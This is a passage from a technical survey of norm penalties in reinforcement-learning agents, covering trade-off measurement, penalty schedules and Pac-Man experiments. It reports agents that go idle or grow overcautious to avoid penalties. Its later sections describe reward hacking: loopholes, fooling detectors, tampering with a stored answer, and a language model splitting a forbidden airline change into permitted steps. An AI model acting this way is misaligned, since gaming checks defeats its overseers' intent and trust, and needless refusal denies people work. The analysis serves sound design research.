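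The collapse is also easy to miss, because when a model stops answering, its average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends tracking task success, violations and each reward component separately, as well as the total reward.

Che and colleagues address this by making the model answer every question during training and state its confidence. The model is rewarded for correct answers and for accurate confidence, and developers decide after training how confident the model must be to give an answer. With this method, the smaller model answered about 80 per cent of questions, up from 47 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent.

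### Why penalties can teach when every attempt fails

Penalties that arrive before any success can also be useful. Suppose a language model makes four attempts to repair a program and all four fail. With a reward only for success, every attempt scores 0, which is also the group's average, so GRPO gives the model no learning signal. If one attempt deletes files and is penalised 1 point, the rewards become −1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of −0.25. The destructive attempt is now 0.75 below average and the others are 0.25 above it, so the model learns to avoid deleting files even though it cannot yet repair the program.

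Li and Shi, in work separate from NormGym, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model that could fix almost none of the bugs they gave it. When they rewarded only successful repairs, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. They then added penalties for actions such as repeating a failed command, and credits for running tests and making checked edits. Productive actions rose to 6.5 per attempt in one training run and 11.4 in another, though the model still fixed no bugs. The credits directly rewarded some of the productive actions, but the penalised actions also became rarer.

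In the example of the four attempts, an attempt with no commands at all would also score 0. When every attempt fails, the penalty may be the model's only guide, and doing nothing is the surest way to avoid it. Li and Shi propose four rules for preventing this:

1. Penalize specific actions that a machine can check, never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid a penalty for unproductive steps is to take no steps.
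2. Keep the reward for completing the task as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant act. For example, a model that loses reward for changing a file it has not read should gain some for reading the file first.
4. Make sure the model performs the compliant act early in training, if necessary by showing it demonstrations, and choose a check that is hard to game.

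The clearest evidence for the second rule comes from theorem proving. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a penalty for each failed proof step and no reward for finished proofs. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress rescued only one run in three.

Rewarding the outcome is not always enough to keep an agent acting, either. In a simulated airline customer-service task, Li and Shi added general rules, such as confirming before taking a risky step. These rules had little to do with what earned reward, and the model soon stopped taking risky steps. This did not happen when Li and Shi used rules from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, and phased them out early. But that model did no better on average than one with no rules.

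Unlike the rewards for compliance that make agents stall, the credit in the third rule is given for fulfilling a duty that is currently in force, so a model earns nothing by waiting. Keeping the credit too long can still distort behaviour. In one set of file-handling tasks, models trained with a permanent credit drifted towards long, overcautious runs, so Li and Shi recommend phasing it out once compliance stops improving.

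Demonstrations matter most when the model would never find the lawful route on its own. Li and Shi built a task in which the model had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its prompt stated the rule, so a credit for reading it had no effect. Every method based on reward alone ended with no successes. After a single demonstration, the model learned to succeed every time, including on new versions of the task.

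A demonstration also helps the designer diagnose inaction. If a lawful run earns more under the full reward than waiting does, the agent has probably not explored enough. If it earns less, the reward needs to change.

On TerminalBench, penalties cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, and not because the model stopped acting. The penalized model took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with about 4 for the model trained only on outcomes. Both models rarely completed a task there, but in Li and Shi's own system-administration and customer-service tasks, models had high success rates and almost no violations.

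Li and Shi chose the penalised actions by hand, and a designer in a less familiar field might overlook important ones. Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells an agent that makes phone calls and handles customer service on people's behalf. The paper uses such calls as its main example, but none of the experiments involved real calls.

### Introducing the penalty gradually

Another remedy is to let the agent learn its task before the penalty reaches full size. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a four-legged robot that had to walk at a given speed but learned to stand still, because standing still avoided several penalties. The remedy, which the paper credits to Hwangbo and colleagues, was to multiply the penalties by a factor k:

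reward = reward for following the commanded speed − k × penalties

The factor starts at 0 and slowly rises to 1, so the robot learns to walk in any way it can and then refines its gait.

The speed of the increase matters. Suppose that, under NormGym's rule about even-numbered turns, an agent has learned to reach both goals in 30 turns with 15 violations. Its return is 20 − 3 − 15 × 20k, or 17 − 300k. Finishing lawfully in 60 turns returns 14, which is better once k passes 0.01. Waiting for 200 turns returns −20, which is better than the unlawful route once k passes about 0.12. The agent should discover how to finish lawfully between these two points, while its learned route still returns more than waiting. If k rises at a constant rate, this period is only about 11 per cent of the increase. Raising k slowly at first would give the agent more time.

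In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) penalised actions that change an agent's ability to pursue other goals, gradually raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.1 over 3.9 million steps. In one set of SafeLife worlds, the agent earned 98 per cent as much task reward as an agent without the penalty and caused just over half the side effects. With a final weight of 0.5 it became more cautious, and with larger weights it stopped moving. A gradual increase therefore does not prevent inaction if the final penalty is too large.

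The most direct test is in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024). In 15 simulated control tasks, agents lost reward for large movements. One group faced this penalty from the start. Another trained on the task reward alone until a measure of how well the agent was exploiting its own value estimates passed a threshold, when the penalty was added. At the highest penalty weight, agents with the delayed penalty earned at least as much task reward as the others in nearly every task. In several tasks, agents that faced the penalty from the start never learned the task.

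Freitag and colleagues also tested where the benefit came from. Resetting the neural networks at the switch greatly reduced performance, while deleting the agent's stored experience made little difference. The agents therefore seem to have benefited mainly from already knowing the task. In a separate navigation task, Freitag and colleagues left out a collision penalty because early trials showed that it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policy.

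The penalties in these experiments were mostly for wasteful or jerky movement, which an agent can reduce little by little. A norm may require an entirely different route, and practice on the unlawful route may not help an agent find the lawful one. Some of Freitag and colleagues' agents also got worse at the task after the switch, and the results depended on the threshold for switching. Freitag and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Pathare and colleagues in which adding reward terms in three stages made little difference.

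Designers who set a limit on violations can tighten it in stages instead of raising a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) starts with no limit, bases the next limit on how well the agents complied in the first stage, and eventually reduces it to zero. In *SoloParkour* (2024), a walking robot's training run may end when the robot breaks a rule. For less important rules, the maximum probability of ending the run rises during training.

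A temporary reward can serve a similar purpose. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a robot that earned its task reward only at the end of a run but incurred larger penalties while walking. It learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint towards its target. The training included an extra reward that ended once the task reward reached half its maximum.

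With any of these schedules, designers should measure performance under the final reward throughout training. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that sudden changes can destabilize the agent's value estimates or leave the agent suited to an intermediate goal. A penalty that increases gradually also permits violations early in training, which are harmless in a simulator but not on live phone calls. An agent that learns from real customers should therefore start with demonstrations of successful, lawful calls and face the full penalty from its first call.

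## Measuring what compliance costs the task

An agent that stops acting to avoid penalties loses its entire task reward. Most penalised agents lose less, and some improve at parts of their task. To judge a penalty, a designer needs to know how much task reward the agent loses, how many violations it avoids, and whether the loss comes from the norm or from the training.

### The trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots task reward against violations, with one point for each trained agent. A designer can draw one by sweeping the penalty weight:

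1. Train some agents with a weight of zero, to find out what an agent earns if it ignores the norm.
2. Train others with weights spread over a wide range, such as 50, 100, 200 and so on, since the right order of magnitude may be unknown.
3. Test every agent in new runs and record task reward and violations separately. Totals that include the penalties are not comparable, because each agent has a different weight.
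4. Discard any agent that another agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The remaining points form the curve.

When task reward is plotted against violations, the slope between two neighbouring points is the task reward lost per violation avoided. If one agent earns 100 with four violations and the next earns 70 with one, each avoided violation lowers task reward by 10 on average. The curve can have gaps because some compromises are not the best policy at any fixed penalty weight.

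A sweep over penalty weights normally requires new training for every weight. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) instead trained one network on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia. They gave each car random penalty coefficients between 0 and 1 and included them in its observations. Cars with a low coefficient for leaving the road hit the road's edge more often, but raising the coefficient above 0.25 made no difference.

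Collisions were harder to attribute to one car's coefficient. A car with a collision coefficient below 0.1 was involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although only about 19 per cent of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. The other car's coefficient made little difference, so cars with high coefficients were still hit by cars with low ones. Sisask and colleagues did not compare these counts with the cars' progress at each setting, so the counts do not show how much progress the cars gave up to avoid collisions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses the same technique and fixes the coefficients at a "careful-driver" setting after training.

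### Three kinds of cost

Part of the lost task reward may be reward that the agent could earn only by breaking the norm. A trading agent that may not spoof loses the profits from spoofing, and better training cannot recover them. An agent may also be too cautious and miss opportunities that the norm allows, as when a robot that must keep out of one hospital ward avoids the whole floor. Finally, a penalty can impair learning, so that the agent does worse at parts of the task that the norm does not affect.

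A designer can estimate the forbidden reward by counting the violations of an agent trained on the task alone and multiplying that number by the reward from each one. Counting how many lawful opportunities each agent takes can reveal overcaution. Poorer learning is likely if agents trained under the same penalty differ widely, or if another algorithm earns more reward with as few violations. These losses can overlap, since an agent that has not learned to tell lawful opportunities from unlawful ones may avoid both.

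The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Only a change to the norm can recover reward that the norm forbids. A more precise violation condition or a lower penalty weight may reduce overcaution, and longer training or a different algorithm may improve learning.

### Pac-Man under six sets of norms

All three costs appear in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, the 2026 study in which Neufeld and colleagues combined normative restraining bolts with neural networks. Their agents played Pac-Man in a 5-by-18-square maze with 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. Each food pellet earns 10 points, eating all of them wins the game and earns 500, and every step loses 1. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends and the player loses 500 points. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can briefly eat ghosts for 200 points each. The maximum score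 is 1,795, or 995 without eating ghosts.

The six sets of norms were:

| Set | Norms |
|---|---|
| Vegan | Do not eat ghosts |
| Vegetarian | Do not eat ghosts, except that blue ones are permitted |
| Hungry | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
| Hungry vegan | The hungry and vegan norms together |
| Hungry vegetarian | The hungry and vegetarian norms together |
| Hungry penalty vegan | The hungry and vegan norms, plus a duty to stop for one turn after eating a ghost |

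Neufeld and colleagues used two learning algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits the size of each adjustment. Both algorithms received 83 facts about the game, such as the ghosts' positions, along with the states of the norms' automata.

### Searching for weights by trial

The exact method for computing penalty weights was infeasible in a maze of this size, so Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 trials for each set of norms, using software that chose weights between 50 and 5,000 based on earlier results. Each trial trained five policies and tested each one on 1,000 games. Training a policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a search that trained every policy for that long would take about 2,500 core-hours.

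A search also needs a rule for deciding which result is best. Under a strict ranking of norms, a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions would stay in the garage, because every trip carries some risk of a collision. Neufeld and colleagues therefore softened the ranking by giving each policy the score

ζ = average task score / maximum task score + Σ bʷ × (1 − average violations / maximum violations)

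The sum is over the norms, and w is a norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms and ties allowed. A large enough b reproduces a strict ranking, while with a smaller b, a big improvement on a lower-ranked norm can outweigh a slight loss on a higher-ranked one.

Suppose policy X breaks the higher of two norms in 4 per cent of runs and the lower in 60 per cent, while policy Y breaks the higher in 6 per cent and the lower in 10 per cent. X is better under a strict ranking. But if their task scores are equal and b = 10, so that the lower norm counts a tenth as much as the higher, X gets 96 + 4 = 100 points for compliance and Y gets 94 + 9 = 103. X scores higher than Y only when b is above 25.

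Under the same formula, the car can score higher by driving than by staying in the garage. With one norm, at most one collision per trip and otherwise perfect task performance, driving scores 1 + b(1 − p), where p is the chance of a collision. Staying in the garage scores b, so driving is better whenever p is below 1/b. With b = 10, the value used in the search, driving would still be better with a collision on almost one trip in ten. That may be acceptable in Pac-Man, but a real car would need a far larger b. The choice of b therefore implicitly sets how much risk to accept in exchange for task performance.

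*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes a more direct approach. The designer sets acceptable levels of risk for the most important rules, and lower-priority rules are used to choose among the policies that meet those levels. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, use a similar method in a driving reward, where each level of objectives has a quarter of the weight of the level above. They put progress near the top because a car may learn to stay still if progress has the lowest weight.

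Neufeld and colleagues tested how b affected the hungry vegetarian set, in which the hungry norm ranked higher. Raising b slightly reduced violations of the hungry norm but greatly increased violations of the ban on eating ghosts that are not blue. The score also rose because Pac-Man ate more forbidden ghosts.

For the vegan norm, the search selected a weight of 1,637, about eight times what a ghost is worth. As the weight increased, violations and scores both fell and then levelled off, so the exact value mattered little once it was high enough. Neufeld and colleagues repeated the search in the merchant game and compared it with the exact method, which looks for the smallest sufficient weights. The two methods found different weights but led to the same policy.

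### What the vegan norm cost

For the final tests, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new policies for each combination of norms and algorithm, and each policy played 10,000 games. Reusing the results of the best trial would have exaggerated performance, because the best of 100 trials is partly lucky. All figures in the table are averages. "Forbidden ghosts" means those that the set of norms prohibits or, for agents trained without norms, all ghosts.

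| Norms | Algorithm | Games won | Score | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Violations of the hungry norm per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 84.2% | 1,490 | 3.71 | 0.65 |
| None | PPO | 85.2% | 1,498 | 3.64 | 0.73 |
| Vegan | DQN | 93.1% | 869 | 0.009 | – |
| Vegan | PPO | 89.2% | 839 | 0.005 | – |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 89.9% | 1,214 | 0.053 | – |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 87.7% | 963 | 0.024 | – |
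| Hungry | DQN | 82.4% | 1,438 | – | 0.12 |
| Hungry | PPO | 83.2% | 1,441 | – | 0.056 |
| Hungry vegan | DQN | 18.1% | 44 | 0.093 | 0.41 |
| Hungry vegan | PPO | 81.7% | 909 | 1.03 | 0.036 |
| Hungry vegetarian | DQN | 89.4% | 1,223 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Hungry vegetarian | PPO | 86.4% | 1,194 | 0.40 | 0.048 |
| Hungry penalty vegan | DQN | 77.4% | 856 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Hungry penalty vegan | PPO | 90.0% | 1,030 | 1.10 | 0.033 |

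The vegan norm reduced the DQN agent's score by 621 points, or 42 per cent. The loss came entirely from ghosts. The agent trained without norms earned about 742 points per game from ghosts and 748 from everything else. The vegan agent earned about 867 from everything else, about 119 more than the agent without norms.

Extra wins account for most of that improvement. Winning instead of being caught is worth 1,000 points, so if every unwon game ended with Pac-Man being caught, a rise of 8.9 percentage points in the win rate would add an average of 89 points per game. The agent without norms trained for 20 million steps, compared with 2.5 million for the vegan agent.

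Chasing ghosts probably exposed the agent without norms to more danger, but it gained 742 points from ghosts and lost only 89 from wins, so its lower win rate does not mean that it had learned badly. On the trade-off curve, the vegan agent lost 168 points for each ghost it avoided, less than the 200 that a ghost is worth.

### Lawful ghosts left uneaten

Overcaution is visible under the vegetarian norms because they still allow Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts. The next table divides the change in score into its parts, counting 200 points per ghost. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

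| Norms and algorithm | Change in score | From forbidden ghosts | From lawful ghosts | From the rest of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan, DQN | −621 | −741 | – | +119 |
| Vegan, PPO | −660 | −728 | – | +68 |
| Vegetarian, DQN | −276 | −360 | +10 | +74 |
| Vegetarian, PPO | −535 | −358 | −217 | +40 |

Both vegetarian agents gave up about the same amount of forbidden reward. But the PPO agent also ate fewer blue ghosts, 0.73 per game compared with 1.82 without norms, while the DQN agent ate slightly more than it did without norms. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the PPO agent had trouble using the information it received to tell the ghosts apart. If so, better information about colour could recover much of the 217 points without weakening the norm.

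They also compared their agents with a 2025 method that uses a planner and a model of the game to enforce norms. Under the vegetarian norms, that method scored 1,139 points with 0.03 violations per game. The DQN agent scored 74 points more but committed about 0.02 more violations per game. Under the vegan norm, the DQN agent scored higher and committed fewer violations.

### Conflicting norms and poorer learning

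The hungry norm alone reduced scores by less than 4 per cent, since eating a ghost early also earns points. It conflicts with the vegan norm but ranks higher, so when the two are combined, Pac-Man has to eat one ghost. The best result is then one vegan violation per game and no hungry violations.

The PPO agent came close, with averages of 1.03 and 0.036, and won 82 per cent of its games. The DQN agent won only 18 per cent and broke the hungry norm in 41 per cent. It ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent of games, so in at least half of its games it must have eaten no ghosts and never reached a score of 100, and neither penalty applied. The averages do not show whether Pac-Man was waiting or was caught early in those games.

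Excluding points for ghosts, the DQN agent earned about 26 points per game with the norms, compared with 748 without them. The PPO agent earned about 702 with the norms and 770 without. PPO's smaller loss shows that the norms do not require a loss as large as DQN's, which suggests that DQN learned less well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN, because the search for the weights for this set of norms used PPO. But DQN had also done much worse than PPO in preliminary tests with weights chosen by hand. When the duty to stop after eating a ghost was added, with weights from a separate search, the DQN agent won 77 per cent of games.

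The hungry vegetarian set shows that a search can also miss better weights. Alternative weights reduced the DQN agent's hungry violations from 0.17 to 0.078 per game and its forbidden ghosts from 0.21 to 0.052, while lowering its score by only 41 points. With b = 10, these weights were clearly better in the final tests.

Results from agents that learn from images of the screen give further evidence that norms can impair learning. DQN agents trained under the hungry norm won 65 per cent of games and scored 1,260 on average, compared with 84 per cent and 1,497 without norms. But the best policy trained under the norm won 86 per cent and scored 1,500, so obeying the norm did not require a lower score. The penalty for staying hungry comes only when the score reaches 100, and agents struggled to connect it with their earlier failure to eat a ghost. Training from images failed when Neufeld and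 colleagues combined the hungry norm with others.

In an earlier Pac-Man study, *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schiehl (2023) ranked a ban on eating ghosts above the task, with a small tolerance. In a small maze, agents that stored their estimates in a table won 95 per cent of games with the ban and 82 per cent without it. The agents with the ban also had a higher average score, 556 compared with 526, even though they ate far fewer ghosts. However, they were trained with a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 0.8 for the others, so the ban may not account for all of the improvement.

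After 9,000 training games in a larger maze, Schiehl's neural-network agent won 17 per cent of games without the ban and 3 per cent with it, and ate slightly more ghosts with it. Neither version had learned to play by then. In another experiment, an agent without the ban won 68 per cent after 54,000 games. The difference between the two versions after 9,000 games is therefore weak evidence of how much compliance reduces wins.

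### Driving and language agents

In driving, obeying a norm can help the task directly, because a crash ends the trip. Abouelazm and colleagues trained simulated cars to cross intersections without traffic lights and added a penalty for coming dangerously close to vehicles and obstacles:

| Traffic | Risk penalty | Successful trips | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | No | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
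| Lightest | Yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| Densest | No | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Densest | Yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

The penalty increased success, but for every two collisions it prevented, about one more car left the road. A plot of collisions alone would not have shown these extra departures, so designers should count violations of each norm separately.

The effect also depends on which norm the designer adds. *MindDrive* (2025) trains a driving model that combines vision and language. A penalty for ignoring stop signs significantly improved the model's overall driving, but a penalty for leaving the planned route restricted exploration and limited further gains. These results contrast with the steep fall in task success that Li and colleagues found in NormGym.

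Low success rates can make it hard to see how much a penalty reduces a language agent's task performance. On TerminalBench, Li and Shi measured a success rate of 12.2 per cent without the penalty and 9.7 per cent with it. They call these rates statistically equal because results varied by 6 to 8 percentage points between training runs, but the difference is about a fifth of the original success rate.

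*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, measures completion and compliance separately. Agents passed every check for violations in 91.2 per cent of 2,640 attempts at tasks with forbidden actions or protected data. Most failures came from leaving required work unfinished. The benchmark did not train the agents with norm penalties, but its two measurements would show whether a penalised agent fails by breaking rules or by doing too little.

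A count of unfinished tasks does not show whether the agent was right to hold back. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) compares matched tasks in which one agent asks another for a favour, with and without a penalty for causing harm. Under the penalty, some agents found safer ways to help, such as granting narrower permissions. Others made no change, even in one case where the favour was safe. The published cases are examples, so they do not show how often agents hold back when a request is safe, but designers can measure this with matched safe requests.

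## How an agent keeps the letter of a penalty and defeats its purpose

An agent with a high task reward and no recorded violations may be obeying its norm, or it may have found a loophole, which is behaviour that avoids the written violation condition but defeats the norm's purpose. The number of recorded violations cannot distinguish these cases, because it comes from the same condition as the penalty. The written penalty is the total penalty the agent incurs under that condition, and the intended penalty is the total it would incur if the condition matched the norm's purpose exactly. A policy that exploits a loophole has a high task reward, a low written penalty and a high intended penalty.

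Training uses only the written cost. A designer who could compute the intended cost in every situation would use it as the penalty. But designers can often work out the intended cost for a small simulated world or for a few runs that people watch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each test world a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaves as intended.

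### A robot in a doorway

Suppose a delivery robot must not block a busy doorway, and the designer subtracts 5 from its reward for each step it stands still there. The robot can wait to one side and then cross in a single step, for a task reward of 14. It can save time by standing in the doorway for four steps, for a task reward of 20. Or it can shuffle back and forth in the doorway for the four steps instead, which wastes a little energy and gives a task reward of 18. Both standing and shuffling block the doorway for four steps, so the designer intends a penalty of 20 for either.

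| Behaviour | Task reward | Written cost | Intended cost | Return with written cost | Return with intended cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits aside, then crosses | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Stands in the doorway | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffles in the doorway | 18 | 0 | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| Stays idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot learns to shuffle. A larger penalty does not help, because a robot that shuffles never incurs it, and 18 is more than 14 at any penalty weight. The penalty causes the shuffling, since standing still would be best without it and any weight above 0.5 makes shuffling better. Recorded violations then fall from four per trip to zero, while people wait as long as before. A limit on violations, a strict ranking or a filter would fail in the same way, because each relies on the same violation condition.

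The designer can instead subtract 5 for every step in the doorway, whether or not the robot is moving. Shuffling is then worth −2 and standing is worth 0. Waiting aside is now the best choice. It is worth 9, because even this lawful route spends one step in the doorway and so loses 5.

The new condition also penalises a harmless crossing, so it works only when the penalty is between 2 and 14. Below that range, the robot earns more by standing in the doorway than by waiting aside, and above it, the robot earns more by staying idle. If a cautious designer raises the penalty to 50, waiting aside is worth −36 and the robot stays idle. Penalising only the second and later consecutive steps in the doorway would remove the upper limit, but the robot could then step out for a moment to restart the count.

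### What the theory of reward hacking implies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward with a proxy, the imperfect reward on which the agent trains. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's expected return. In the doorway example, the proxy is the task reward minus the written cost, and the true reward is the task reward minus the intended cost. Shuffling has a higher return than waiting aside under the proxy (18 versus 14) but a lower one under the true reward (−2 versus 14).

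The paper's main theorem states that if an agent may choose actions at random, with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. By changing its probabilities slightly, an agent can shift these frequencies in many directions. Unless one of the theorem's two conditions holds, some shift raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

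A penalty with a slightly wrong condition or weight is therefore hackable unless the error leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged. But a hackable penalty may still work. With a penalty of 5 for every step in the doorway, the written and intended costs rank the four behaviours in the same order. However, a robot that waits aside on 15 per cent of its trips and shuffles on the others has an average return of 0.4 with the intended cost and −0.35 with the written cost, so it is better than an idle robot under the intended cost and worse under the written one. This makes the pair of costs hackable, but always waiting aside is still the best policy under both.

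The theorem does not show whether training will lead to a harmful policy or how much harm such a policy would do. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also covers failures that are not loopholes. With a penalty of 50, the proxy ranks staying idle above waiting aside, so that pair is hackable too, even though an idle robot blocks nobody.

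If an agent has finitely many policies to choose from, and the points that represent how often each policy takes each action do not all lie on one line, then every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without treating them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition about the line to correct an earlier version of this result. But a designer's own penalty may not be one of the unhackable proxies.

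Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. They conclude that a reward can safely leave things out if all of them together matter less than any single thing it includes. In the doorway example, the condition left out shuffling, which does as much harm as standing still.

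*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition more useful to designers, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. By this definition, the shuffling robot is reward hacking even if the base policy is to stay idle. The robot that waits aside on 15 per cent of its trips is irrelevant, because optimisation would not produce it.

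### Collections of documented cases

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 examples of this behaviour. In one, a robot arm was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 cases of surprising behaviour, many told by the researchers who saw them. The cases were chosen for being surprising, so they show what can happen but not how often. Most of the cases of gaming involve flawed rewards rather than norm penalties, but they are still relevant to penalties because avoiding a loss of 5 raises an agent's return as much as gaining 5 does.

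In a game of hide-and-seek, the hiding agents learned to run away forever. The designers added walls and a penalty for leaving the play area, but the agents later exploited errors in the simulated physics, for example by pushing ramps through the walls.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies exploits by where they act, from the surface features of a text to the tools and logs around an agent. Classifying loopholes by the weakness they exploit in the violation condition is more useful to the designer of a penalty, who has to repair that weakness.

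### Staying just inside a threshold

Many violation conditions contain a number, such as a minimum distance or a maximum speed. The shuffling robot exploits such a threshold by moving just enough not to count as standing still.

Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Peter Whidden trained to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent for every screen that differed from all earlier ones by more than a threshold. The agent stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing screens that counted as new. When Whidden raised the threshold, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

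A penalty that applies past a threshold gives an agent a reason to stay on the unpenalised side. A car that loses reward for passing within one metre of a pedestrian might pass at 1.01 metres without slowing down. This is a loophole only if the danger continues beyond one metre, but a car that drives at exactly the speed limit is obeying the law as intended. If the harm falls gradually with distance, a penalty that does the same leaves the agent less to gain by staying just outside the boundary.

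### Changing what the detector reads

A violation condition depends on a sensor or program to report what happened, and an agent can sometimes change the report without changing its behaviour. In one experiment, people judged from video clips whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

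Another agent had to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game *NetHack*. The Oracle lives between the fourth and ninth levels, but the agent stayed on the first. It ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other creatures, and waited until a monster beside it looked like the Oracle. The success check used only the symbol on the screen, so it recorded a success rate of 40 per cent. Earlier agents had never found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively. A condition that has worked for years may therefore fail with a more capable agent.

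Some agents interfere with the checking program, a behavior Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering. FunSearch, a system that searches for mathematical discoveries by writing programs, found where the computer stored the correct answer to a problem and changed it to one that was easier to match. Detectors that are trained models also make errors.

A penalty can close such loopholes if the designer knows all of them. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot in a room of 25 squares, four of them dirty. A sensor gave the robot a point for each square that stopped looking dirty. The robot could carry the dirt to a bin, but it could also cover it with a rug, or pick it up and never deliver it. Osei counted each of these last two as a violation, so in every run

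sensor points = dirt delivered + violations

The number of violations was therefore an exact measure of how much the sensor overstated the robot's work. When trained only on the sensor's points, the robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. When each violation also carried a penalty of 2, it delivered two of the four patches and covered none.

The formula holds because this robot has only two ways to fool the sensor. The penalty was probably not the only cause of the improvement, because Osei also trained the penalised robot on demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the robot trained without a penalty. Osei used only one room layout, so the results do not show whether the method would work in other rooms.

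### Exploiting timing and the end of a run

Osei's penalised robot still committed one violation in its final test, ending the run with a third piece of dirt it had not delivered. The timing of the penalty may explain this. Picking up dirt earned a point at once, but the penalty for failing to deliver it came only at the end of the 40-step run. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 is worth less than 1 point if it is at least 14 steps away, so picking up dirt that early was worthwhile even if the robot never delivered it. The robot's input also left out the time, so it could not tell when the run was about to end.

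Agents can also exploit a quantity that resets. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game *StarCraft II* that earned reward for damaging enemy shields, which recover over time. Instead of destroying the enemies, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. A robot could exploit a penalty based on consecutive steps in the doorway in the same way, by stepping out to restart the count.

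An agent can also violate a norm between checks without being penalized. In a 2002 experiment, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal. Some of the circuits instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers. Their output fluctuated, but it was stable enough during each 2-millisecond sample to score highly. Similarly, a robot whose speed is checked once a minute could learn to slow down for each check. Checking at random times would make this harder.

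### Splitting an act into permitted parts

A rule may forbid an act but permit each of the steps that add up to it. Anthropic reported an example in the system card for its language model Claude Opus 4.5. In a simulated customer-service test, an airline's policy did not allow changes to basic economy flights, but the model found two ways to move customers to other flights. It could cancel a booking and make a new one, or it could upgrade the customer to a cabin class whose flights can be changed and then change the flights. It could also downgrade the customer afterwards. Both solutions lowered the model's score, because the correct response in the test was to refuse.

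The upgrade also shows how an agent can create an exception to a norm. Alcaraz calls this kind of gaming "norm avoidance" and distinguishes norms the agent makes inapplicable from norms that outside events make inapplicable. A customer who already holds a ticket in a higher class can change flights without avoiding any norm. The merchant in the earlier game, which may extract wood only when it has none, could create an exception by dropping its wood before each new tree. Only the reward it loses for unloading away from the market discourages this.

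Whether the upgrade was a loophole is debatable. The system card calls it one, but the company's announcement of the model calls it "insightful (and legitimate)". If the airline wants to prevent any change to a cheap booking, the upgrade defeats that purpose. If it only wants people who change flights to pay for a better ticket, the upgrade serves that purpose, unless the customer later downgrades and gets the money back. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective way to distinguish gaming from a desirable new solution.

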